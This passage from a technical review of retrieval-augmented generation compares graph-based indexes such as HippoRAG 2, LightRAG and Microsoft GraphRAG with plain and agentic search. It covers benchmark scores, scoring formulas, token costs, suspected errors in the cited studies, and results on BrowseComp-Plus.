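| Null | 91.4 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| All | 65.8 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

The graph's overall lead fell from 5.4 points to 0.2, and its lead on temporal questions fell from 23 points to 5, so more text accounts for over three quarters of the temporal advantage. Length explains most of this result, though Han and colleagues are right that it does not explain everything. Length probably matters less for HippoRAG 2, which returns ordinary passages of the same size as plain RAG's.

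Building the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini also raised Microsoft GraphRAG's score, but only with the stronger reader. The score rose from 71.2 to 75.1 with the 70B reader and fell from 69.0 to 68.7 with the 8B one.

### Combining the two

Plain RAG and Microsoft GraphRAG's local search often succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, the 8B reader answered 13.6% of questions correctly only with local search and 11.6% only with plain RAG. Always picking the right method for each question would score about 80.6%, compared with 69.0% for the better method alone. Some of these differences are probably chance, since a model given different text will answer some questions differently.

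Han and colleagues tried two ways to exploit this. In the first, a language model classified each question as factual or requiring reasoning, then sent factual questions to plain RAG and reasoning questions to the graph. In the second, the reader received the results of both searches. With the 70B reader on MultiHop-RAG, the first improved on the best single method by 1.1% and the second by 6.4%.

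Choosing a search by question type brought only a small gain, which suggests that the type of question is a poor guide to which search will succeed. The gain from combining the two searches is harder to interpret because the reader received about 13,400 tokens, and extra length alone had added five points to plain RAG. The researchers did not compare the combination with a plain search of the same length. On the summary tests, combining did about as well as plain RAG.

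### Novels and medical guidelines

The second study, *When to use Graphs in RAG*, introduced GraphRAG-Bench, a set of 4,076 questions. Its two collections are little-known novels from before the 20th century and the US cancer-treatment guidelines that LinearRAG's tests also used. The questions have four levels. Fact questions ask for one detail, such as the region of France where Mont St. Michel is. Complex reasoning questions require connecting facts from different places. Summary questions ask for an overview, such as a character's role in the story. Creative tasks require the model to retell events in a new form, such as a newspaper article.

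GPT-4.1 extracted a graph of fact triples from each collection, then wrote questions from connected parts of it. Other models and human checkers removed questions that the text did not support. The questions should suit systems that build a graph, because they come from one. Complex questions were supposed to require at least three triples each, but the complex questions about the novels needed only 2.6 on average.

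GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Plain RAG gave it five passages of up to 256 tokens, which a reranker had chosen from the search results.

| Task | Plain RAG | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft GraphRAG, local | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 | 58.6 |
| Novels, complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Novels, summaries | 51.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 48.9 |
| Novels, creative | 38.3 | 48.3 | 39.1 | 23.8 |
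| Medical, facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 | 63.3 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Medical, summaries | 65.8 | 63.1 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| Medical, creative | 60.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 | 67.9 |

On the novels, HippoRAG 2 matched plain RAG on facts and led by ten points on complex reasoning. On the medical guidelines, its lead on complex reasoning was only 3.4 points, probably because plain RAG already retrieved 86.5% of the evidence for complex questions there, compared with 64.5% for the novels.

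The gap also depends on the reader model. With Qwen2.5-14B in place of GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG 2 led plain RAG on complex reasoning by about eight points on both collections. Microsoft GraphRAG's local search scored 47.0 on the complex medical questions with GPT-4o-mini and 61.6 with Qwen2.5-14B, so the lower score may reflect a problem in that run.

The study's test of larger collections, described earlier, appears to contain a copying error. Plain RAG's reported score on complex questions about novels fell from 58.6% to 43.2% as the text grew, but its four scores on the smallest collection are identical to its four medical scores. HippoRAG 2's four scores in the same test match its main results on the novels. If plain RAG's should match too, its starting score was 42.9% and there was no decline.

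### A different test with the same name

In *GraphRAG-Bench*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe an unrelated set of 1,018 college-level computer science questions based on 20 textbooks. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.7% on it without documents. BM25 raised this to 71.7%, the original HippoRAG to 72.6% and RAPTOR, the best system, to 73.6%. Two graph systems scored lower than the model did without documents.

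The scores differ by at most about four points, so the test mostly measures what GPT-4o-mini can answer without retrieval. RAPTOR answers about 19 more questions correctly than BM25. Xiao and colleagues suggest that RAPTOR's tree of summaries suits the chapter structure of textbooks.

### More evidence and worse answers

*When to use Graphs in RAG* reports that, on complex questions about novels, the first HippoRAG retrieved much more of the needed evidence than plain RAG but gave worse answers. Evidence recall here is the share of the facts in the reference that the retrieved text supports. Context relevance is the share of the retrieved text that bears on the question. ROUGE-L measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, in the same order.

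| System | Evidence recall | Context relevance | Answer accuracy | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64.5 | 82.1 | 42.9 | 15.4 |
| HippoRAG | 87.9 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 11.2 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 69.8 | 85.8 | 53.4 | 33.4 |
| RAPTOR | 67.8 | 61.3 | 38.6 | 11.7 |
| LightRAG | 85.5 | 37.5 | 49.1 | 24.2 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 73.0 | 39.1 | 50.9 | 24.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 86.7 | 14.4 | 43.2 | 15.1 |

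HippoRAG's recall is high partly because its prompts are longer, and a longer prompt usually contains more of the evidence. On the novels, its prompts averaged 7,208 tokens, about eight times as many as plain RAG's 879.

Irrelevant text probably distracted the reader and contributed to the worse answers, but it cannot fully explain them. LightRAG's context was even less relevant than HippoRAG's, yet its answers scored ten points higher. In the table, ROUGE-L follows accuracy far more closely than either retrieval measure does, which suggests that the form of the answers also affected their scores.

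The accuracy measure is

accuracy = 0.75 · F1 + 0.25 · similarity

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

The similarity compares the embeddings of the answer and the reference. For F1, the answer and the reference are both lists of statements. TP counts the statements they share, FP those found only in the answer, and FN those found only in the reference. Suppose the reference has two statements and the similarity is 0.8. An answer scores 95 if it contains only those two statements. If it also contains four other true statements, its F1 is 0.5 and it scores 57.5. The measure lowers an answer's score for including true details that the reference omits.

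The summary questions show signs of this effect. On the novels, HippoRAG's answers covered 85.6% of the required evidence and HippoRAG 2's covered 70.8%, but HippoRAG 2 scored higher for accuracy, 64.1 to 48.7. On the medical summaries, plain RAG's answers covered 78.5% of the evidence and HippoRAG 2's only 46.1%, yet their accuracy differed by less than three points.

Each system in this study used its own default method to generate answers, and *RAGU* had found that HippoRAG 2's default prompt produces very short ones. HippoRAG 2's ten-point lead over plain RAG on complex questions may therefore be partly due to its shorter answers. Han and colleagues used the same script for every system and found a gap of only half a point on multi-hop questions about novels. They also used different questions, passages and a different embedding model, so the two studies do not establish how large the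 real gain is.

### Tokens per question

These are the average numbers of tokens per question on the novels, from the tables in *When to use Graphs in RAG*:

| System | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 |
| FastGraphRAG | 4,204 |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local | 38,707 |
| LightRAG | 100,832 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global | 331,375 |

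By these figures, global search used 377 times as many tokens as plain RAG. It scored about the same on complex questions (43.2 against 42.9) and 24 points lower on fact questions.

The paper's text gives much smaller figures than its table for two systems, up to 40,000 tokens for global search and about 10,000 for LightRAG. Global search sends many prompts for each question, so the smaller figure could be the size of one prompt. It is also close to the table's figure for local search, which suggests a possible mix-up. For LightRAG, the text's figure is more believable because the settings limited the retrieved text to three blocks of 4,000 tokens. The table's figure is probably about ten times too high.

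The figure of 1,008 tokens for HippoRAG 2 probably understates its token use, because it seems to cover only the prompt that produces the answer. HippoRAG 2 also calls a language model to filter triples, with a prompt that includes seven worked examples. When Han and colleagues counted every call on LoCoMo, the test of long conversations, HippoRAG 2 used 11.3 million tokens during retrieval and 4.7 million to write the answers. Including indexing, it used 17.4 million tokens and scored 52.5 overall, while plain RAG used 4.9 million and scored 51.1.

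Building a graph index takes many language model tokens, which plain RAG avoids almost entirely. To index one novel of about 56,000 tokens, the language model processed or wrote 330,000 tokens for HippoRAG 2, 474,000 for LightRAG and 655,000 for Microsoft GraphRAG.

### Why LightRAG's scores disagree

LightRAG performed very poorly in the tests by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues but was competitive in the other two studies that included it. The plain search in the table is NV-Embed-v2 in the first two rows, BM25 in the third and dense retrieval with a reranker in the last two.

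| Test | Reader | No documents | Plain search | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, average F1 | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.4 | 57.0 | 6.6 |
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, average F1 | GPT-4o-mini | 33.1 | 55.7 | 13.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| *When to use Graphs in RAG*, complex questions on novels | GPT-4o-mini | – | 42.9 | 49.1 |
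| *When to use Graphs in RAG*, complex questions on novels | Qwen2.5-14B | – | 42.4 | 40.3 |

The measures differ greatly. F1 on short answers is zero when a reply shares no words with the reference. The accuracy measure for the novels gives a quarter of its weight to similarity, so a wrong answer on the right topic might still earn 15 or 20 points. But this raises every system's score, so it cannot explain why LightRAG scored close to plain RAG in one test and far below it in another.

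Answer length cannot explain the near-zero scores either, because a correct answer in a full sentence still gets partial credit, and these tests called for short phrases. LightRAG's answers exactly matched the reference on 0.5% of the MuSiQue questions, compared with 17.6% for the same Llama model with no documents.

The implementation is the most likely cause of LightRAG's low scores. The HippoRAG 2 paper used LightRAG's local mode, which leaves out its search by theme, whereas *When to use Graphs in RAG* used the hybrid mode, which includes it. The HippoRAG 2 paper's list of settings also gives a maximum community report length for LightRAG, which has no community reports, but not for Microsoft GraphRAG, which does, so the two columns appear to be swapped, at least in print. Changing the reader from Llama to GPT-4o-mini doubled LightRAG's average score but left it well below the score with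 no documents, so Llama was not the only problem.

The competitive scores are not strong evidence for LightRAG either. Its gain on the textbook questions amounts to about five questions out of 1,018. Its lead on the complex novel questions disappeared when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the answers. Its ROUGE-L also fell from 24.2 to 9.9, which suggests the answers had changed in form. In one comparison by Zeng and colleagues, LightRAG's 72% to 28% win over plain RAG disappeared once they controlled for the order and length of the answers.

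## Search in several rounds

Instead of linking passages in advance, a system can search, read the results, and use what it finds to search again. An ordinary index is enough, because the second query can include the name of the bridge entity that the question leaves out. This moves computation from building the index to answering the question, since a language model has to run between searches.

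### IRCoT

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) described IRCoT, which HippoRAG's designers later compared with their own system. IRCoT first searches with the question and collects a few paragraphs. The language model reads them and writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query. IRCoT adds the new paragraphs to the old ones, and the model writes another sentence. The loop stops when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps. The model then answers from the collected paragraphs, at most 15, using a separate prompt.

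A run on the Alhandra question could go like this:

| Round | Query | New passage | Sentence the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In which district was Alhandra born? | The footballer | Alhandra was born in Vila Franca de Xira. |
| 2 | Alhandra was born in Vila Franca de Xira. | The town | Vila Franca de Xira is in the Lisbon District. |
| 3 | Vila Franca de Xira is in the Lisbon District. | None needed | So the answer is: Lisbon. |

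The second query contains the town's name, so even BM25, which IRCoT uses, can find the passage on the town without a graph. Since the first passage reveals Lisbon, the model could also stop after one search.

Trivedi and colleagues tested IRCoT with a version of GPT-3 on 500 questions from each data set. The table gives answer F1, and its last column shows how many more of the supporting paragraphs IRCoT found than a single search did.

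| Test set | No retrieval | One search | IRCoT | Gain in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 | 11.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 | 22.6 |
| MuSiQue | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 | 12.5 |

The single search could also return up to 15 paragraphs, so the gain does not come from a higher limit. Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters, scored higher with IRCoT than GPT-3, with 175 billion, did with one search.

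### How an early mistake carries forward

IRCoT never removes a sentence from its chain of reasoning. If the model names the wrong person in round one, that name goes into the next query, which retrieves passages about the wrong person.

One of Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' path-finding questions asks for a book published in 2012 by an English author who won a Whitbread Award. IRCoT chose Kate Atkinson, who had won the award for a book published in 1995, but the intended author was Mark Haddon. Atkinson fits two of the clues, so the first passages would have given the model no reason to reject her.

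Reasoning is even more error-prone without a fresh search at each step. One of Trivedi and colleagues' questions asks when the governorship ended in the city where the writer of *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. After a single search, GPT-3 correctly named Pope John XXIII but wrote that he died in Rome, so it answered 1870. IRCoT placed his death in Vatican City and gave the right year, 1952. The researchers also checked 40 reasoning chains per data set by hand. IRCoT produced 50% fewer chains with a factual error than the single search did on HotpotQA, and 40% fewer on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

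Searching at every step reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. Mo and colleagues found in their hop-by-hop count that the risk grows with the length of the chain.

### Search-o1, Search-R1 and Graph-R1

IRCoT searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs to. Three systems from 2025 leave that decision to the model, which is what people now call agentic search. Fan and colleagues describe all three in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*

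Search-o1 uses prompts alone. The model reasons until it lacks a fact, then writes a query between two markers. The program pauses the model and runs the search. A second prompt then has the model extract only what helps with the current query, or report that nothing does. The model continues reasoning from this short extract, so long documents do not fill its context.

Search-R1 trains the model to search, using reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model makes several complete attempts, each with its own searches and answer. An attempt earns a reward for a correct final answer, and in Fan and colleagues' version also for following the required format. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the group:

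advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / scaling factor

Suppose the model tries the Alhandra question five times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.4. Subtracting that average gives the right attempts 0.6 and the wrong ones −0.4, before scaling. Training then makes every step of the right attempts more likely and every step of the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

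The reward does not depend on how the model reached its answer. If the model finds the passage on the town but misreads it, the attempt counts as a failure, while a guess of Lisbon from the first passage gets the full reward. Fan and colleagues report a case in which Search-R1 had to say whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion, both in Istanbul, are in the same neighbourhood. The model searched only for the mansion and supplied the mosque's location from memory. It correctly answered no, so it would have received the same reward as if it had searched carefully for both.

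Graph-R1 uses the same kind of training for an agent that searches a graph. A language model first builds a hypergraph, in which one link can join more than two entities, and the agent then queries it for facts.

### Plain and graph indexes behind the same agents

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark, RAGSearch, to find out whether searching repeatedly makes a graph unnecessary. They tested the same agents with plain dense retrieval and with five graph-based indexes: HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG, RAPTOR, Microsoft GraphRAG and HyperGraphRAG (the kind of hypergraph that Graph-R1 uses). Each graph search returned at most five results. The questions came from full test or validation sets, including 7,405 from HotpotQA, 12,576 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2,417 from MuSiQue.

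The same study also tested GraphSearch, an untrained agent that first splits the question into smaller ones, such as who painted *The Worship of Venus*, where that person died, and how often plague struck there. After drafting an answer, it checks whether the evidence supports every step and writes further queries if it doesn't. This gives it a chance, which IRCoT lacks, to catch an early mistake.

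The tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. An answer counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Each cell gives the percentage correct with plain retrieval, then with whichever graph index did best on that data set.

| Agent | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46.6 / 48.3 | 32.1 / 32.8 | 58.6 / 57.7 | 19.0 / 46.7 | 35.5 / 62.6 | 21.0 / 48.0 |
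| Search-o1 | 38.2 / 38.3 | 25.8 / 28.0 | 58.7 / 59.5 | 33.8 / 42.8 | 29.6 / 65.6 | 12.6 / 32.4 |
| GraphSearch | 58.3 / 61.2 | 36.3 / 44.8 | 68.7 / 72.5 | 38.2 / 58.6 | 47.4 / 79.9 | 13.3 / 55.3 |
| Search-R1 / Graph-R1 (trained) | 48.7 / 46.7 | 33.1 / 36.2 | 64.0 / 66.2 | 35.8 / 53.4 | 33.6 / 66.3 | 14.4 / 40.8 |

On the first three sets, which mostly ask for single facts, the graph rarely added more than three points. On the three multi-hop sets, it added 9 to 42 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that agentic search narrows the gap but that a graph is still crucial for multi-hop questions. The averages over the three multi-hop sets only weakly support the claim that agentic search narrows the gap.

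| Agent | Plain retrieval | Best graph index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Trained | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

The paper reports that the gap between the graph indexes and plain retrieval fell from 27.23 points with one search to an average of 26.59 with the two untrained agents, Search-o1 and GraphSearch. The gap was smaller under Search-o1, because the graph indexes did worse while plain retrieval stayed the same, and larger under GraphSearch. With the trained agent, the gap was less than two points narrower than with one search. With plain retrieval on MuSiQue, all three agents scored lower than a single search.

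The second half of the conclusion has a more serious problem, because the plain and graph indexes did not cover the same documents. Plain retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with about 21 million passages. The graph indexes held only the paragraphs supplied with the questions, which include every supporting passage and number at most about 126,000 for the largest of the three multi-hop sets. The graph agents had a far easier search, so the gap reflects the size of the collection as well as the value of the graph. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues searched the same pool with both methods, HippoRAG 2's lead in answer F1 stayed below ten points on all three sets.

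Comparisons among the graph indexes are more reliable, and HippoRAG 2 ranked first on average for multi-hop questions under both untrained agents. Under Search-o1, RAPTOR and Microsoft GraphRAG scored below plain retrieval on HotpotQA, even though they searched a smaller collection.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. GraphSearch writes long answers, which are more likely to contain the reference answer, but its F1 on HotpotQA was only 6.0 with plain retrieval and 5.5 with a graph. By F1, repeated searching reduced the graph's lead on HotpotQA, the easier set, from 13.6 points with one search to 2.5 with Search-o1 and 6.1 after training. On MuSiQue, the harder set, the lead rose from 12.1 points with one search to 19.6 with Search-o1 and 19.1 after training.

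Fan and colleagues also found graph retrieval more stable. On HotpotQA, the score varied by 1.03 points for Search-o1 with plain retrieval and by 0.22 with HippoRAG 2. After training, it varied by 0.95 and 0.18. These variations are all small next to the differences in accuracy. More surprisingly, retrieval recall in the same test hardly differed, at 81.7% for Search-R1 and 83.5% for Graph-R1 with HippoRAG 2, although their accuracy differed by 19 points. If the recall figures are what they appear to be, most of the graph's advantage arose after the evidence had been found, perhaps because it returned fewer distracting passages.

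With Search-o1, a larger model slightly shrank the average gap over four data sets, from 7.8 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.2 at 32 billion. On MuSiQue alone, the gap grew from 19.8 to 23.4 points.

Building the indexes cost the following, with GPT-4o-mini doing the extraction and summarizing. The first two columns are per million tokens of text.

| Index | Hours | Cost | Seconds per search | Tokens returned |
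|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | 0.68 | $0 | 1.18 | 4,600 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1.19 | $2.85 | 1.00 | 3,229 |
| HyperGraphRAG | 1.37 | $3.93 | 0.77 | 1,680 |
| RAPTOR | 1.70 | $6.38 | 8.40 | 814 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 1.72 | $13.19 | 1.16 | 22,160 |

The paper gives no figures for the plain index, which needs an embedding model but no language model. The number of tokens returned varied 27-fold, so the same number of results did not contain the same amount of text.

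### Frontier models on BrowseComp-Plus

Qwen2.5-7B is a poor guide to what current agents can do. *CAFE* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder test, the model's answers exactly matched the reference on 4.4% of questions, and on 7.7% after training.

BrowseComp-Plus has 830 questions that combine several obscure clues, and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The collection includes documents that people have verified as evidence, about six per question on average, and others chosen because they look relevant but aren't. Because the collection never changes, researchers can swap the retriever and keep everything else the same, which is impossible on the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) compared retrievers this way and found that stronger ones raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches.

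Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *CORE* that GPT-5.4 answered 94.9% correctly in November 2026. Memory can account for little of this, since a 30-billion-parameter research model answered only 4.6% without search. CORE uses no graph. For each query, it finds 300 passages by embedding and rescores them with a slower model that compares individual tokens, as ColBERTv2 does. It keeps up to ten of them and shows the agent only the most relevant snippet of each. The agent can ask for more of a document it has already found, and CORE replaces repeated snippets with short references.

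These details of the interface between model and index moved scores by ten points or more, as much as most of the gains reported for graph systems. With the 30-billion-parameter model, embedding search alone scored 62.6%. Rescoring and snippets raised this to 70.8%, and letting the model reread documents and removing repeats raised it to 80.1%. With GPT-5.4 and the same passage index, two other sets of search tools scored 84.7% and 91.5%.

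Other collections are still difficult. On 232 questions over about six million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 with CORE scored 51.3%, after an average of 42 searches per question instead of 17. Over 553 million web documents, it answered 39 of 57 questions correctly (68.4%). The two tests use different questions, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of collection size.

### Agents with only keyword search

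*Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) tests agents that search with BM25 and no embeddings. Each search ranks up to 1,000 documents but shows the agent only the first five excerpts. The agent can then page through the ranking or open a document, and it has five minutes per question. With GPT-5.5, it answered 83.1% of questions correctly. With GPT-5, it answered 74.6% correctly, and the whole test cost $95. An earlier agent that used GPT-5 with a strong embedding retriever answered 73.0% correctly, and its test cost $361.

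Two BM25 settings explain much of this. Their usual values suit short passages, but the documents average over 5,000 words. Hsu and colleagues raised k₁ from 0.9 to 25, so that repeated words keep adding to a document's score, and b from 0.4 to 1, which corrects fully for length. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 64% to 82%. They chose the values using questions from the test itself, which probably inflates the result a little.

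Keyword search alone still seems to score below the best systems. GPT-5.4 scored 73.3% with it on the full test, more than 20 points below its score with CORE. The two studies used different time limits and judges, but these are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Finding the evidence was seldom the main obstacle. With GPT-5.5, 94.7% of the evidence documents appeared somewhere in the rankings, but the agent saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. The first figure is a lenient measure, because 13 or 14 searches returning 1,000 documents each could cover up to an eighth of the collection.

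Frontier models also have IRCoT's weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8%, lower than GPT-5.5, and Hsu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to what they call "premature branch commitment". They give the example of a search for a ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside. Both models might try a famous chain first. When the chain doesn't fit, GPT-5.5 tends to go back to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 tends to keep searching for the chain. Claude Opus 4.7 also made about half as many searches per question (6.8 against 13.5), so giving up early may also have lowered its score.

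*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and removes the index. Its agents search the raw files with command-line tools such as grep, which prints every line that contains a given string. An agent can search for one name, filter the matches by a second clue, and read the lines around a hit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions this way at a total cost of $1,016, compared with 69.0% and $1,440 with an embedding retriever. The agents improved mainly because they could check exact details inside the documents they found, rather than because they found more of the right ones. The method has to scan the files on every search, so it suits a folder of documents better than hundreds of millions of web pages.

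### What a prebuilt graph can still do

These BrowseComp-Plus experiments show that strong agents can connect scattered evidence without a graph. The questions resemble HippoRAG's path-finding questions, since the answer has to fit several clues at once. None of the experiments combined a frontier agent with graph-based retrieval, so they do not test whether a graph would raise the scores further.

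The BrowseComp-Plus collection has about 520 million words, or roughly 690 million tokens. At Fan and colleagues' rates, indexing it with HippoRAG 2 would cost about $2,000 and take 34 days without parallel processing, and indexing it with Microsoft GraphRAG would cost about $9,100. Hsu and colleagues ran all 830 questions with GPT-5.5 for $292, or 35 cents each. Even if the HippoRAG 2 graph halved that cost, it would pay for itself only after about 11,000 questions. For the collection of 553 million web documents, which has 400 billion tokens, a HippoRAG 2 index would cost over $1.1 million.

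A graph makes more sense when the collection is fairly small and stable, many people query it, and answers must come quickly. An agent may spend minutes on a question, while HippoRAG 2 takes a few seconds, and the first HippoRAG was at least ten times cheaper per question than IRCoT. A graph may also help when the model is too small to plan its own searches, but the size of that benefit is uncertain because the collections in RAGSearch were unequal.

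The two approaches can also be combined. IRCoT, for example, got better results when it used HippoRAG as its retriever. An agent could use a graph as one of its search tools, following links when a query contains an entity in the graph and searching by keywords or embeddings otherwise. With an inexpensive index such as LinearRAG's, trying this would take little more than computing time.
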